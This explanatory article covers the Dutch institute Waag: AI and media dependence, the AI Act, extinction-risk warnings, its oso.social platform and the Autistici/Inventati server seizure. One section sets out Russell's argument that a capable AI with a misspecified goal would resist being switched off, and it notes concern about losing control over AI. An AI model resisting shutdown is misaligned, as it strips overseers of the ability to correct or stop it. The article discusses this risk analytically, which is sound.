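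AI is changing how news reaches the public, and Waag argues that this makes news media more dependent on large technology companies. It is also exploring whether European and open-source language models could give them more autonomy. A publisher can run an open model on servers of its choice, adapt it, and keep using it if the supplier raises its prices. But it needs computing power and expertise, which a small newsroom may not have.

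The work fits a wider aim in Waag's research agenda for 2025 to 2028, which names "public AI" alongside data commons and public code, with stewardship and transparency as the central principles (Waag, 2025). A publisher that moves from an American company to a European one gains a supplier under European law, but this does not by itself make the model public in Waag's sense, because a company still decides how it works.

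### The AI Act and the warnings about humanity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. That year Waag invited Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, to give its annual State of the Internet lecture, and Waag's Sander van der Waal took part in the panel discussion. It remains to be established what Waag itself asked of the lawmakers and what it thought of the Act's later amendment. The AI research agenda gives some idea of the rules Waag favours. In it, van der Burg and van den Ende wanted the public to help set minimum standards for how transparent and explainable AI systems must be.

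In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Waag responded to such warnings in its January 2024 plan, writing that the real danger was the unchecked power of the technology companies that own AI, and that this power already undermined the sovereignty of individuals and states.

Waag sees all technology as a product of human choices, so in its view, describing AI as a threat in its own right hides those choices and the people who profit from them. Critics who share this view often add that the heads of the leading AI companies were among the statement's signatories, and that talk of a distant catastrophe can divert attention from the harm these companies' products do now.

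Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell see a danger in AI systems themselves. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that it is very difficult to specify a goal completely, and that a sufficiently capable system will pursue the goal it has, including any mistakes in it. Such a system would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. This argument applies whoever owns the system, and does not require it to be malicious or conscious.

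Waag's starting point does not refute this. People can build something and still fail to control it, as the makers of many chemicals and financial products have found. Waag's own researchers Van der Burg and van den Ende come close to saying so when they write that people develop AI, but that it increasingly operates without anyone beside it to check what it does. Some of their respondents also worried about this. Of the 967 who said what they associated with AI, 88 mentioned humans losing control over machines.

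The two concerns are compatible. If a public institute with no commercial motive built a very capable system, Waag's objection would largely no longer apply, but Russell's would remain until someone could verify what the system was aiming at. A company's system that obeyed its owner perfectly would answer Russell's objection but make Waag's more serious, because the owner could do far more with it. The concerns can also reinforce each other, since companies competing for market power have less reason to wait for safety tests. Waag therefore has good grounds for saying that corporate power is a danger, but not for saying that the warnings are really about that.

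Some policy measures serve both people concerned about companies' power over AI and people who fear the systems themselves. These include outside inspection and the research into transparent AI that Waag helped to promote. Open release is more contentious. Waag sees publishing a model's code and design as a way to take power away from the company that made it, but those who fear the technology also worry that nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous.

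## From criticising social media to running a platform, 2018 to 2026

On 23 October 2026 Waag opened oso.social, a non-profit social media platform. Until then it had mostly criticised the large platforms and helped others look for alternatives. "Complaining is pointless," Stikker said in Waag's launch statement. She thought too much was at stake to wait for big tech to accept society's rules, and that it was better to build something else.

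A recent dispute had shown how slow the legal route can be. Earlier in 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocked the accounts of several queer and feminist organisations. On 20 May a law firm sent Meta a formal demand on behalf of Bits of Freedom, the campaign group Repro Uncensored and the organisations affected. The demand relied mainly on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle content. The coalition wanted Meta to block an account only after a human had established a serious reason, to name the rule broken, and to provide a contact person.

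Most of the accounts have since returned, according to Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?*, so pressure on Meta may have worked. But Meta still holds the accounts and their follower lists, and could block the accounts again. Waag's strategy director, Sander van der Waal, blames the business model. He told NPO Radio 1, in *Nieuw Nederlands social platform als tegenwicht tegen big tech*, that companies such as Meta want as much profit as possible, which is not in the user's interest. On this view, a law can correct individual decisions but does not remove the profit motive behind them.

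### How open social media works

Open social media uses shared protocols, which are sets of rules for exchanging messages, so people can choose one provider and still reach users of another. Email is the usual comparison. A Gmail user can write to a Proton Mail user because both companies' servers follow the same protocol. Instagram does not work this way, so anyone who leaves it loses their followers.

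Waag works mainly with two of these protocols. One is ActivityPub, a World Wide Web Consortium standard (Ruthardt and Freihse, *Dezentrale Social Media Plattformen als Chance für ein resilientes Informationsökosystem*). It connects a network called the Fediverse, whose best-known software is Mastodon. A single Mastodon server usually stores its members' accounts, displays posts, sets the house rules and moderates. Members who move to another server can take their followers along if the old server passes on the new address, but their old posts stay behind.

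The AT Protocol, developed by the American company Bluesky, connects a network called the Atmosphere. It splits up the work that a Mastodon server does alone. One provider can store an account while a second supplies the app, a third selects the posts in a feed and a fourth labels harmful content. Because an account's identity does not depend on the provider that stores it, users can move their posts and followers to a new provider. Users with a backup and a recovery key can do so even if the old provider has disappeared.

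The AT Protocol therefore makes it easier to leave, but an app that shows the whole network has to process a huge number of posts, which few organisations can afford. A small club can run a Mastodon server by itself. Waag wants to connect the two networks, and in *Waag is building open socials with oso.social* it also promises a bridge to Matrix, a protocol for private messages.

### From a Mastodon server to the newsrooms

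Waag set up its own Mastodon server in 2018. In 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and many users looked for alternatives, Waag and PublicSpaces held an evening to introduce them to the Fediverse, as described in Waag Futurelab's *Mastodon and the federative internet* (2022). Waag left Twitter, by then called X, in 2024. Its Mastodon server, waag.social, has stayed small, with 236 active users in March 2025.

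Waag still has accounts on the commercial platforms Instagram and LinkedIn, which it calls a pragmatic choice to reach a wider audience. It publishes on its own website first and then links to it from elsewhere. Most people stay on a network because the people and organisations they follow are there, so anyone who leaves alone loses an audience. This is a good reason to persuade organisations to move together.

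Waag began trying to do that in early 2025, when it launched the MakeSocialsSocialAgain campaign with Bits of Freedom, PublicSpaces and two other groups, according to Waag Futurelab's *Waag explores and designs alternative forms of social media*. In July it brought news media and civil organisations together at the official residence of Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, where they signed a declaration that they wanted to move from "big tech to public tech".

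The meeting later drew criticism. In November 2026 the platform Agrifacts published documents it had obtained from the city under the Dutch freedom of information law. Peter Olsthoorn discussed them in *Overeenkomst NRC, Volkskrant, Nu.nl en Follow the Money met gemeente Amsterdam* on Netkwesties, a Dutch site about internet policy. The city's head of technology had given Waag €5,000 for the meeting. The newspapers present had not reported that they had signed anything, and Olsthoorn asked whether they had put their editorial independence at risk. He also complained that Stikker often appears in the same papers and is hardly ever contradicted there.

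Philippe Remarque, the editor-in-chief who oversees the newspapers of the publisher DPG Media, told Netkwesties that the meeting was not secret and that Stikker had brought together people who were thinking about how to escape big tech's grip. By July 2026, Waag had also described the meeting on its website. Neither point fully answers the criticism, since readers of a newspaper's articles on Meta would reasonably want to know that the paper had signed a declaration against big tech. Publishers also compete with these companies for advertising. Still, €5,000 for an evening and a meal is weak evidence that the city influenced anyone's reporting.

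The declaration led to a practical trial, the Living Lab, in June 2026. Follow the Money, De Correspondent, de Volkskrant, Nu.nl and NRC take part. Waag Futurelab's *Van big tech naar public tech in Waag’s Living Lab Open Socials* sets out three routes:

- Individual journalists get help to open an account on Mastodon or Bluesky and find their audience.
- News organisations run a Mastodon server for their readers and learn to moderate it.
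- Participants design their own feeds, with rules for sorting and filtering posts, and ask readers what they think.

Waag uses the feedback to improve the software and plans to publish a toolkit in early 2027. The Ministry of Economic Affairs contributes money through CLICKNL, the innovation consortium for the creative industries. The lab says it aims to help people switch from platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, but the routes concentrate on Mastodon and Bluesky, which are more like Twitter. People who mainly watch short videos may find little there to replace those videos.

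Waag writes in *Open Socials* that four of the news organisations have started their own initiatives since the declaration. It confirms that they are experimenting, but this does not commit them to closing their Instagram accounts.

### What oso.social offers and who pays for it

Waag built oso.social with Eurosky, a European non-profit organisation that works on the AT Protocol. *OSO.social*, an article in the journalism magazine Villamedia, also names the two as partners (De Goeij, 2026). Because the platform uses the AT Protocol, its members can reach people on Bluesky from the first day. The timeline resembles Twitter's and includes posts from news organisations. Van der Waal said it should encourage people to click through to the news sites, whereas commercial platforms try to hold their attention. He expected this to appeal to publishers, who have been getting less space on Facebook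 and Instagram.

The first version is a public test, and Waag expects a beta version in January 2027. The number of people who have joined is unclear. The newspaper Trouw is also trying out the platform with about 150 readers in a Dutch Journalism Fund experiment.

It is also unclear what oso.social costs. Waag has asked the public for donations, and its wider programme on open social media receives the ministry's money for the Living Lab. In Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech*, Olsthoorn reports that Waag received €4.4 million in subsidies in 2025, up from €3.6 million the year before. He objects that a large part goes on high salaries, including €152,000 for Stikker.

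Her pay is below the legal maximum and equals about 3.5 percent of those subsidies. Research organisations normally spend most of their money on staff. It is more useful to ask how Waag will pay for moderation and servers once the project money ends, because a platform with many members needs both every day. It is unclear whether Waag has replied to Olsthoorn.

He also doubts that there is enough demand. PubHubs, a Dutch network with strong privacy protection, took five years to develop and has attracted hardly any interest. Hyves, a revived Dutch network, grew quickly at first but could not sustain that growth. Members of oso.social can at least talk to people elsewhere in the Atmosphere, so the platform can be useful to them before all their friends join.

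Moderation on oso.social still depends partly on the American company Bluesky, although the platform stores its data in Germany with the hosting company Hetzner. According to the terms of use that Netkwesties cites, oso.social relies on Bluesky's labels to detect illegal content until its own moderation is ready, and assesses complaints itself where possible.

Waag's promises about moderation are also hard to reconcile. Before the launch, oso.social's *we zijn [bijna] open* promised a platform without toxic content. In its launch statement, Waag added that no single party could completely ban an account from open social media. But someone has to decide what is toxic, and a platform that hides an account from all its members has effectively banned it there. The protocol's advantage is that the person can keep the account and use it in another app. A meeting at Waag on 10 December 2026 will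 cover moderation, with a specialist from Blacksky, a network in the Atmosphere that serves Black users.

### Facebook, a Dutch bill and a European association

While Waag was opening its own platform, it also joined a call for the national government to stop using Facebook for its communication. The Firewall, a foundation that takes legal action against big tech, made the request in a letter to the Tweede Kamer in late October 2026, on behalf of itself, Waag and ten other organisations.

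The coalition relied largely on the government's own research. The Firewall's *Coalitie van maatschappelijke stichtingen roept het Rijk op te stoppen met Facebook* reports that a 2022 privacy assessment found it unclear what Meta did with visitors' data. Meta's algorithms also determined which followers saw a message, although the government has to inform citizens equally. The data protection authority later also advised the government to stop using Facebook.

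In June 2024, state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen wanted to end her ministry's use of Facebook. According to Hartholt (2026), in *Hoe de overheid jarenlang worstelde met Meta en uiteindelijk verloor*, Meta had refused to supply information about the privacy risks and demanded that she ask for written permission before discussing the negotiations, even with parliament. Her ministry prepared to close several pages, but more than two years later the cabinet decided to stay. It gave more weight to reaching the public than to the advice of privacy lawyers, who had wanted to leave.

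Her successor in this field, Eric van der Burg, told parliament on 15 October that the use of Facebook would continue with no deadline for stopping. He referred the question of whether to stop to a council of government communication officials. The coalition wrote after that decision, and the policy has not changed so far.

The government stays for much the same reason that Waag keeps its Instagram account. The cases differ because people can ignore Waag but sometimes need information from the state. If the government also publishes everything on its own websites, nobody has to use Facebook to find it, although visitors who do still give Meta their data. Waag also has an interest in the matter, because the Firewall lists oso.social among the alternatives and a ministry that opened an account there would bring the platform users and prestige.

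A Dutch bill could restrict the large platforms more directly. In autumn 2026 Barbara Kathmann, a member of parliament for the opposition party PRO, announced the bill, which targets algorithms that keep people scrolling. She believes consumers deserve protection from tricks that make them addicted. Netkwesties complained that the media had reported the announcement without finding out what the law would contain. There is no evidence that Waag helped to prepare the bill, although Kathmann and Waag share many concerns.

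Waag presents itself as a co-founder of European.Social, a movement for open social media that launched an association in Berlin on 4 November. Waag says over 150 organisations and almost 700 individuals participate in the movement. The signatories of the declaration in European.Social's *The European Social Stack* call on governments and public broadcasters to favour open European networks when publishing and to fund the development of those networks. They also intend to develop shared moderation tools and a European-run bridge between the Fediverse and the Atmosphere.

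The movement's declaration accepts networks funded by advertising or venture capital, whereas Waag presents the absence of a profit motive as the main difference between oso.social and big tech. An open protocol makes it easier for people to leave a commercial network, but the company running it still has a reason to hold their attention.

### The Autistici/Inventati server

A police seizure in Amsterdam brought Waag into a dispute over how much power the United States has over European internet services. Autistici/Inventati (A/I) was an Italian volunteer collective that offered free email and websites to activists. Disruption Network Lab's *Sovereignty Shutdown* puts its size at 20,000 email accounts, 10,000 blogs and 1,500 websites. On 26 August 2026 the US government designated A/I a terrorist organisation, alleging that it ran digital infrastructure for antifa, the militant anti-fascist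 movement.

A/I lost its domain name, its PayPal account and its Italian bank account, and decided just over a week later to close. PublicSpaces, Waag and 36 other organisations wrote to the Tweede Kamer on 17 September, asking it to protect European organisations and their users against foreign sanctions.

Under Italian law, A/I had to dispose of its possessions before dissolving. It asked a Waag employee to collect a server from a data centre at the Amsterdam Science Park, but the police had already taken it on 13 October. According to Waag Futurelab's *Do Not Obey in Advance*, nobody had told A/I. Waag's management informed journalists and, at A/I's request, looked for a lawyer. It became clear only the next day that the police had acted for the United States.

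A police spokesperson told NRC about the American request, "You simply carry that out," according to *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I* (de Koning, 2026). The police were making a full copy of the server to send to the United States and would then return the server to its owners. Three days after the seizure, the public prosecution service had still made no official statement, according to *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

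The legal basis is a treaty the two countries signed in 1981. It covers investigations into offences that carry at least a year in prison in both countries, as Vrij Nederland's *Hoe onze politie handlanger werd van Trump* (2026) explains. A/I is not suspected of any crime in the Netherlands or Italy. That alone does not make the request invalid, since a country can help investigate someone it does not itself suspect. But somebody in the Netherlands should have checked whether the alleged conduct would be a crime there, and it is unclear whether the prosecutors did.

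The title of Waag's statement comes from the historian Timothy Snyder, who warns that people strengthen authoritarian rulers by giving them what they want before they are forced to. Waag sees this in the companies that dropped A/I for fear of American penalties. Stikker wants organisations to have somewhere to object to a designation and a procedure for defending themselves. She argues that Europe otherwise gives up its digital autonomy in advance.

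Her argument fits some of these decisions better than others. A European bank may have a real choice, but it risks losing access to the American financial system and would need protection against American penalties. PayPal is an American company and has to obey American sanctions. The police were answering a formal request under a treaty, so the remedy there would be a stricter Dutch check on such requests. The Dutch cloud industry, which has no obvious sympathy for A/I's politics, has also demanded an explanation because it fears that organisations will stop trusting the Netherlands with their data.

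Members of parliament from four parties have asked the government questions about the case. They include Teunissen and Dobbe (2026), whose questions appear in *De inbeslagname van een server door de Amsterdamse politie*. Kathmann, who had already raised the sanctions in September, called the seizure a dangerous precedent.

A/I has filed a complaint with the Amsterdam District Court. It argues that it had no chance to defend itself against the sanctions, that handing over a whole server is disproportionate, and that the seizure discourages free expression. Waag Futurelab's *Autistici/Inventati dient klaagschrift in bij rechtbank na inbeslagename server* also explained how other people with data on the server could file a complaint. A former volunteer told NRC that the server was encrypted and held nothing that could harm users.

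A/I wants the court to declare the seizure unlawful and order the copy destroyed. If the copy has already reached the United States, a Dutch judge will have little power over what happens to it. The hearing is due on 9 December 2026.
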